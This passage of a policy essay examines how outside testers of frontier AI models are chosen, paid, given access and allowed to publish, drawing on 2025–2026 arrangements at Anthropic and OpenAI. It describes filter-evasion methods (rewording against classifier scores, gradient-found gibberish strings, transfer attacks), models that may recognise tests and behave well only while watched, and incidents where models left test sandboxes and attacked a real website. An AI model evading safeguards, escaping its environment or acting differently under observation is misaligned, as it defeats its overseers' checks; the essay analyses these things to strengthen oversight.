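Even if donors and former colleagues influence findings, the direction of that influence is not obvious. A donor with Anthropic shares might prefer a mild report on Claude and a harsh one on GPT, while a donor who gives because he fears that AI could kill everyone might prefer alarming reports on both. A developer's fee has a more predictable effect, because the developer nearly always benefits from a favourable report. Donors also have less control over a particular finding because they usually fund an organisation for many projects at once, although a large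 donor could still decline to renew.

Evaluators need some people who have worked in the industry, so past employment there is a less useful sign of a conflict of interest than whether someone is about to evaluate a former team, still owns shares, or is negotiating for a job.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to adopt now. It may embarrass developers into avoiding the worst arrangements, but testers will still want the next contract, so it works best alongside rules that forbid certain ties between testers and developers.

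A ban on other business would address the Accenture problem directly. American financial regulators took a similar approach in 2003, when they restricted auditors' non-audit work for their clients and made them disclose more of it. Under a ban, AI testing would lose some large companies that have staff and money to spare. A firm that only does testing would also still be just as keen to keep its client.

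Rotation forces a developer to change testers after a set period. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported it for financial auditors, but Congress did not include it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under Gujarat's old rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator also had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off those who cheated. False passes were still common, but the regulator hardly enforced these rules, so they might work better elsewhere. However, plants could also use each change of auditor to pick another lenient one.

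Some proposals would license evaluators but let developers choose among them. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is probably right, but a licence does not remove that dependence, so the licensing body would have to re-check evaluators' work and withdraw licences from those who do it badly.

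A pooled fund would go further than a licence. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set criteria for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors would rotate and have a protected way to report interference.

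The sums are affordable. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in this example. A voluntary fund is weak because developers could leave it, so if two companies supplied most of the money, the fund's managers might avoid assessors those companies disliked. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, help set up the fund.

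A levy would prevent developers from withdrawing funding, because the law would require every covered developer to pay. Illinois already divides the administrative costs of its AI safety act among large developers, so legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits. They would have to decide who spends the money, and a hostile government could cut the budget or favour testers who share its priorities.

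Random assignment stops the developer from choosing its own red team, which funding reforms can still allow. A fund or regulator would keep a list of qualified teams for each risk, remove those with conflicts of interest, and draw one by lot. Even with only three qualified teams in biology, the developer could not count on getting the most lenient one. The draw could produce a bad match, and a new team needs time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive. The developer would also have to accept the draw, either by law or under a commitment it could not quietly drop.

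The Gujarat evidence supports combining assignment, central payment and re-checks over any gentler remedy. Re-checking gets the least attention in AI proposals, and a fund could start immediately by paying a second team to repeat a sample of tests with the same access and budget.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

An AI version of the Gujarat experiment would need a measure as reliable as a pollution reading to check testers' reports against. A public body could create one by having a few engineers secretly weaken the safeguards in test copies of a model, for example by making a filter miss requests in a certain language. Developers would choose and pay half of the testers, and a fund would assign and pay the rest. Both groups would get the same access, time and budget, and the researchers would count how many of the planted flaws appeared in each group's published reports. Duflo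 and colleagues cite a similar proposal from economic theory, which is to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If developer-chosen testers reported 60% of the flaws and assigned testers 80%, researchers would need about 80 flaws in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if results within each team were correlated. That is hard with a handful of developers but possible over many model versions. The testers would know they were in a study and might take extra care, so the results could understate the problem.

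Weaker evidence would be quicker to collect. Researchers could compare what testers told a developer privately with what they published. SecureBio assesses some companies for a fee and others for free, so researchers could also make a rough version of the Gujarat comparison by comparing its paid and unpaid reports. If developers published a list of everyone they had invited to test each model, several years of lists would show whether critics were invited back less often. If critics kept their access and assigned testers found no more planted flaws than hired ones, the case for pooled funds would be much weaker, and the money might be better spent on giving testers more time.

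## How much access and time external testers get

Even honest, well-funded testers can miss a weak safeguard if they have only four days, or if they see refusals but can't tell which part of the system produced them. Developers usually decide how much time and access testers get, and they publish little about either.

### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and added a filter that reads every question and answer. A tester with an ordinary account on the **released system** attacks the same system a criminal would. If she gets a recipe, she knows the safeguards have failed, but if she gets nothing, she can't tell whether the training, the filter or something else stopped her.

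A **pre-release version** lets an external tester run the same attacks while the developer can still delay the launch. But the results apply to the released product only if the developer keeps the same model, filters and settings.

An external tester with access to a helpful-only model can work out how much the safeguards contribute. If the helpful-only model answers 90 of 100 dangerous questions correctly and the protected model answers 3, the safeguards stop nearly all plain requests, and she can start testing disguised ones. If the helpful-only model answers only 4, the safeguards had almost nothing to stop, and the protected model's score of 3 is little evidence of how well they work. If she can also switch the filter on and off, she can learn which layer of safeguards stopped the requests.

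**Reasoning traces**, the text that some models write before they answer, help testers distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. They may also show that the model has identified a likely test. They are not a full record, though, because language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match the process that produced those decisions.

Testers can attack a safeguard much faster when they can see its scores and logs. Many filters give each message a score and block it if the score is above a threshold, say 0.80. If a tester's first attempt scores 0.97, a reworded one 0.88 and a third 0.81, she knows she is getting close. Without the scores, she would see three identical refusals and might give up.

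Access to the probabilities behind a model's word choices also saves testers time. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a limit of 100 queries an hour, testing a single prompt would take 30 hours. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

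With access to the weights and activations, a tester can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. A program can use gradients to search for wording that makes a refusal less likely, often a string of gibberish that no person would think of typing. The tester can also alter the activations directly, or retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether it still refuses.

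### The dispute over black-box testing

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a tester who can only send prompts and read answers can prove that a model fails but not that it is free of failures. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on which ones the tester thinks of. The tester also can't examine a filter separately from the model. A developer that knows the tester's prompts can train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying flaw.

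They also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. This information helps a tester decide where to look. For instance, if she knows which examples the developer used to teach the model to refuse, she can try requests unlike them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, reflect how the system behaves in practice, and expose fewer of the developer's secrets. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

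One argument for giving safeguard testers access to gradients, which criminals using a hosted chatbot can't see, is that attacks computed on one model can work on another. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Another argument is that many black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating what a white-box tester could read directly. A hired team has days to make estimates that criminals can spend months on, so deeper access partly makes up for the team's shorter time.

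I find this persuasive as an argument for finding weaknesses, less so as an argument for measuring how serious they are.

An attack that works only with access to the model's gradients may not work through the public product, so the tester should try it there before calling the safeguard broken.

The case for white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internals, is stronger when models can recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, more prompts may only produce more good behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to have this access. It had already raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception could have reflected awareness of the test.

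### Three proposed levels of access

The EU Code asks for "appropriate" access and accepts three standards for it: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a level of access for each:

- **AL1** is black-box access before release, including a helpful-only version, reasoning traces and the ability to switch filters on and off. Testers also learn how the filters work and how well they perform, and get at least the Code's 20 business days.
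- **AL2** adds retraining on the tester's own data, word probabilities, the filters' responses to each message, and a detailed description of the developer's own test methods.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters, along with their thresholds, the developer's collection of attack prompts and its full internal test reports. Testing lasts longer than 20 business days.

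They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, and AL2 for a model much more capable than the last. They think developers could offer AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental, because in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access.

Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" in a system card unless the card also lists what the testers could do.

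More access of one kind can't always make up for a lack of time or of another kind of access. A tester with five days doesn't have time to read a thousand pages of documentation. Access to the model's word probabilities can save her some time because she needs fewer samples, but no amount of documentation will reliably reveal a hidden trigger that only shows up in the model's internals.

### Eight recent tests

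The table compares eight outside assessments from 2025 and 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe the two Claude Sonnet tests, and Brundage and colleagues describe the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test. The other details come from OpenAI's statements and reports by eWeek and NPR. "Not given" marks a detail missing from these accounts, though the developer or tester may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Tester | Version and access | Time | Was the released version tested? |
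|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | Pre-release; depth not given | One week | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Pre-release; depth not given | A week or less | Not given |
| o3 | Outside assessors, not named | Early versions and final launch candidates | Not given | Probably, in some tests |
| gpt-oss | Outside reviewers, not named | OpenAI's methods and results | Several weeks | Reviewers judged OpenAI's experiment |
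| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Included private statements about OpenAI's expectations | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Hacking requests from OpenAI; Codex to automate attacks | Not given | Not given |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Agents with internet access and no cyber filters | 122 runs; hours not given | No, the filters were off |
| Astra | SecureBio | Pre-release; depth not given | Four days | Not given |

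No row has a clear yes in the last column. The o3 testers come closest, but a launch candidate and the filters around it can still change before launch. Only the GPT-5.5 testers clearly attacked a model's safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak, but a reader can't judge how much protection the safeguards gave without knowing whether finding it took six hours or six weeks.

The longest assessment with a known duration was the gpt-oss review, which covered documents rather than the model itself. Known times for testing a model range from four days to a week, well short of AL1. Eight cases are too few to generalise from, and developers may give other testers longer.

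Government institutes have had deeper access to safeguards than these rows suggest. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the filters' scores. Testers with that access could get much more done in a week than they could through a chat window alone.

### Present practice across the field

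Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer. The pilots with the deepest access they knew of still worked through an API, the connection that software uses to reach a model. These pilots also gave evaluators some combination of reasoning traces, helpful-only versions of the model, limited internal documents, a single staff interview and private company assurances about specific claims. Some shared only a few examples of the model's reasoning. Evaluators almost never saw training data or model internals.

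Poor service also wastes the time testers do get. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of running, and overloaded providers that substitute a weaker version of the model without telling anyone. In a four-day test, a fault that takes up one day uses a quarter of the tester's time. A tester who doesn't notice the substitution may report on a model that no customer uses.

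These findings rest partly on the writers' own experience, because published accounts give so little detail. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found reporting quality had declined over time. The more recent embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 last much longer, and thezvi reports that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months.

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually run existing methods and find obvious weaknesses, but they lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. This seriously limits their ability to test a new kind of filter, because its designers have probably already tried the existing attacks.

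Giving testers more time before launch also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model while they work. One compromise is to give them several weeks with a nearly finished version, then a few more days to repeat their best attacks on the final one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final version. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, before a pre-launch test would have begun. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument. The final version still matters most for testing safeguards against criminal customers.

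### The mutual-privacy problem

Deeper access exposes the developer's secrets to the tester, and testing through the developer's computers exposes the tester's secrets to the developer. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to hide. They call the problem mutual when this happens in both directions at once.

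A red-teamer may need to see a filter's design, which the developer wants to keep secret because a leak would help criminals. The developer may also want to read her prompts to make sure she isn't misusing a helpful-only model, but a developer that sees her attacks can block them before the test ends.

A developer may routinely store test prompts and later train on them without intending to cheat. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. Such training spoils the same test for the next model. The EU Code forbids developers to store or analyse test inputs without permission, but a tester can't easily check compliance. Some prompts are also dangerous in themselves, such as those a government tester has written using classified knowledge.

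Testers also need to know which version they are testing. A cautious model tends to do well in safety tests, while a more obliging one may please customers, so a developer could be tempted to show testers one and sell the other. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would make versions easy to compare, provided someone checks that the identifier belongs to the model that is running. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" from outside.

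### Technical remedies and their limits

**A research API** lets testers run their own programs on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. However, the API's answers can gradually leak the model. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone, and some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. Developers will therefore want to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over these refusals.

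In a variant, testers get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them to run on the real model. This works well for a planned measurement but badly for an attack, because the real model may not have the same weaknesses as the mock one.

A secure room at the developer's offices gives testers more freedom with less risk of theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. But the room mainly protects the developer, because the tester's attacks still run on the developer's machines, where its staff could record them.

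Cryptography and special hardware could protect both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove, for instance, that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Existing enclave methods also require all parties to be online at the same time.

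*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. Benchmarks suit this approach because their questions are fixed, so a program can run them and return a score. Red-teaming suits it less well because a red-teamer has to read each answer before deciding what to try next, and hiding the attacks from the developer removes its easiest way to notice misuse.

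Apollo Research proposes that an outsider assess whether a training run has taught a model to scheme. Like an auditor, the outsider would see the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Readers would then have to trust the outsider's judgement, so it again matters who selects and pays the outsider.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers who give external testers access risk losing weights and trade secrets. They also risk revealing how to defeat a filter, because a tester may learn its threshold and weak points. The developer's staff also have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

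Events in 2026 made these fears more concrete. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which models had reached real systems from test environments run by a third party. In a separate OpenAI evaluation run by the testing firm Irregular, a supposedly isolated model could reach the internet, and it attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario.

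The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside assessments can't replace a developer's own work, but it considers them especially useful when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. A general policy of minimal access fits poorly with this view, because testers most need to see a safeguard's design when the safeguard is new.

Casper and colleagues reply that secure rooms, research APIs and confidentiality agreements can reduce the risk to a level developers already accept from their own staff. Employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than external testers do, because rival companies regularly recruit them. Charnock and colleagues point to temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester opens, and rules that give each person only the access they need.

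The comparison with employees is fair for trade secrets but weaker for the theft of a model. An employer has more control over its staff than over visitors, and Casper and colleagues admit that, without outside legal backing, developers may struggle to make on-site auditors follow the rules as reliably as employees do. White-box testing of closed models also has almost no track record, so nobody knows how often it would lead to a leak. This uncertainty justifies starting with AL2 and a few testers, but not limiting tests to four days, because a tester who has passed the security checks is not much more likely to steal a model in her third week than in her first.

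### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that developers have promised to open their operations to outside evaluators. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A team could spend two months with a model's weights, learn exactly what information about pathogens the model can produce, and still have no evidence about the filter that keeps this information from customers.

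External testers also need enough people to use the access they get. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, and six specialists with a narrow question could do better than he expects. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

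A developer could settle much of the argument about how much access is enough by publishing a few facts about each test, none of which would help a criminal:

- identifiers for the tested and released versions, and a list of the changes between them
- which safeguards were on, and which scores, traces and internals the testers could see
- the hours of skilled work, the number of queries, and the time lost to faults
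- the hour at which each successful attack came, and whether it depended on special access

SC Media similarly says testers should record the version and configuration used in each run. If a fault is found three months later, they could then tell the developer which results it affected.

The timing of successful attacks would be especially useful for judging whether a test ran long enough. If a team finds eight weaknesses in its first week, six in its second and seven in its third, the test ended too soon. If it finds eight, then one, then none, more time with the same methods would probably add little, although a different team might still succeed.

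Developers could measure the value of deeper access. Two equally skilled teams would attack the same safeguards for 20 days, one with black-box access and the other with the filters' scores and design as well. They would then try every successful attack on the released system. If the black-box team had found nearly all the attacks that worked there, developers would have a good argument for keeping their filters' details private. If it had missed half of them, a black-box test that found nothing would be poor grounds for releasing a dangerous model.

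## Who controls the scope and the publication of findings

The contract a tester signs before starting work determines what she may examine and publish, so she can have months of access to a model and still tell the public almost nothing. Developers and evaluators argued over such contracts in autumn 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

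### Six contract terms

Suppose a red team spends three weeks attacking a developer's biology filter. It gets past the filter in 31 of 100 attempts, but it never tests the account monitoring that might have caught a real criminal. How much of this the public learns depends on six terms:

- **Agreed scope** fixes which risks and systems the team may test. If the contract covers only the filter, the team has to leave the monitoring alone, however weak it looks.
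- **Confidentiality** defines what the team must keep secret and for how long.
- **Review of drafts** lets the developer read the report early and comment on it. The team can reject the comments.
- **Redaction** lets the developer take out certain passages. The contract may limit the grounds, for example to details of attacks.
- **Approval** means that the team can't publish anything until the developer agrees.
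- **Disclosure of limits** lets the team say what it didn't examine, what the developer withheld, and whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

A developer that gives up the right to approve publication can keep nearly the same power by defining confidential information broadly. If everything the team learns during its work is confidential, the developer can redact the figure of 31 as well as the attacks behind it. Contract extracts published by OpenAI treat a tester's own work product as confidential. Reuters has seen a contract that lets a developer stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent.

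A developer gives up the least by letting the team disclose the limits of its testing, since the team can name the account monitoring as untested without revealing how it works. If the contract forbids even that, the team could publish an accurate report on the filter and leave readers to assume that someone had checked the rest.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did two jobs at OpenAI under different terms. The better known was their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first planned for the three researchers to spend two days on site. Reuters reports that this grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete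 records.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also disclosed that a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

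No contract clause creates that pressure, and OpenAI could benefit from it without asking for milder wording. The report still embarrassed the company, so the pressure had limits, but readers can't tell how much it changed the report. Emphasis matters in a long report because a journalist may read only the opening page.

The other job, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, was a pilot study of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions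 on their own.

The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Readers could not tell whether it left out anything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later evaluations.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

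In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's reason for wanting outside evaluators. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Reuters quotes him as saying that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

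Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier", according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Within days the company added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Comparing embedded evaluators to employees works much better for access than for publication. Employees can read a great deal of confidential material but publish almost none of it, and embedded evaluators need the same access with more freedom to publish. Neither pledge settled who would decide which facts were too sensitive to publish. Bank supervisors are also a poor model for publication, because they report to a regulator that can act on confidential findings, while METR reports to the public and has no such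 powers.

### The October negotiations

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks, who may have favoured one side. They said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

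The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators at work. That would discourage theft, but an engineer might say less about a safety problem with a company observer in the room. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could leave a small organisation dependent on a single developer for most of its work. The companies evidently didn't apply the ban to whole organisations, since METR now works with both of them, but they may apply it to individuals.

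Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

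These replies narrow the disagreement but do little to refute the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators. A trial period makes some sense because a new team is more likely to misunderstand the systems or publish something dangerous by mistake. But new evaluators have the least bargaining power, and a developer could keep its veto for years by regularly bringing in new ones. OpenAI did not explain in its reply how it defines confidential information, which matters as much as whether it approves the full text.

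### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, only in person and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

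KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to that inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

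OpenAI disputes their interpretation. It says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", each more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders say an internal investigation found a serious breach of trust that the employees' public letter did not mention. They deny dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and say the company generally keeps individual employment matters private.

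Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI was right about all three. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them about problems they would not know to look for, and employees will be cautious if they can't tell what help would breach policy. The dismissed employees warned in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to prove.

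Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though on a smaller scale than METR had proposed.

### Anthropic's terms

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October, a few days after the Reuters story.

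Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly say that a redaction is unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and METR set these categories in advance. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

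To protect its secrets, Anthropic separates the six embedded researchers from the rest of METR. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees. This reduces the risk of leaks and still lets METR work for other developers, but it also means the team can't ask most of its colleagues to check a difficult judgement. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals. It says it generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when a question really requires it, so Anthropic still decides which questions are important enough.

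Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's policy is that a developer can't remove unfavourable findings from SecureBio's reports. Under a first-tier agreement, however, Anthropic could refuse to approve publication, and SecureBio would then have to leave its findings unpublished or break the contract. Anthropic has already let SecureBio publish a pilot review of an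 earlier report, so it may never refuse.

In October, Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said each would receive the internal resources its evaluation needed, which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers. The table gives the main terms in the companies' announcements, as thezvi, Mother Jones and ITPro report them.

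| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring, agreed in outline | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Staff access | Staff selected by OpenAI | Not stated | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not stated |
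| Limits on access | Technical infeasibility, security risks, protection of intellectual property | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | Models and documents approved by OpenAI | Not stated |
| Publication | Two reports, with limited redactions | After redaction of confidential information | After redaction of confidential information | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

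METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run, which gives it real freedom over method. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". In that proposal, published in October, METR wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Because the proposal is public, readers can compare what METR asked for with what it got, even if METR never complains.

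Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will spend its four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each of its two reports will set out methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess.

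OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. This protects readers from being misled, but the report may still be uninformative. For example, Apollo might have to write that it is confident of a conclusion but that readers can't see most of the reasons for it.

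The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. If, for example, an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

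The rule has a fair reason behind it, since an engineer may be mistaken or guessing about another team's work. But it also means that OpenAI learns the engineer's story as soon as Apollo asks for confirmation, and in a small team OpenAI might easily work out who told it. After the October dismissals, that could discourage people from talking. METR's proposal for private staff interviews would not remove this risk if publication still required an attestation.

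Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach it and whom the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, the station's source, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covered the tools and models most important to the safety claims being assessed.

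Ahmad's defence works for a narrow question, such as whether a particular training run rewarded deception, because a team investigating that needs the training data much more than internal messages. It works less well for the job that Amodei described and Altman endorsed, which includes reporting incidents and checking whether a company keeps its commitments. Evaluators doing that job need to come across problems that nobody has listed, and internal messages are an obvious place to look. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

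OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a looser promise than Altman's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed them as more than anyone had forced OpenAI to do, but noted that they fell short of the pledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed that legislation require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was delivering full employee-like access, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

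### Little of this work covers misuse

Most of the embedded work concerns alignment and monitoring. OpenAI's first assessments deal with models during training and internal use, and the "safeguards" in its announcement are mainly tools for catching a model that misbehaves inside the company. None of the four published descriptions includes an attack on a safeguard against customer misuse, such as a filter that stops a customer from getting help with a biological weapon.

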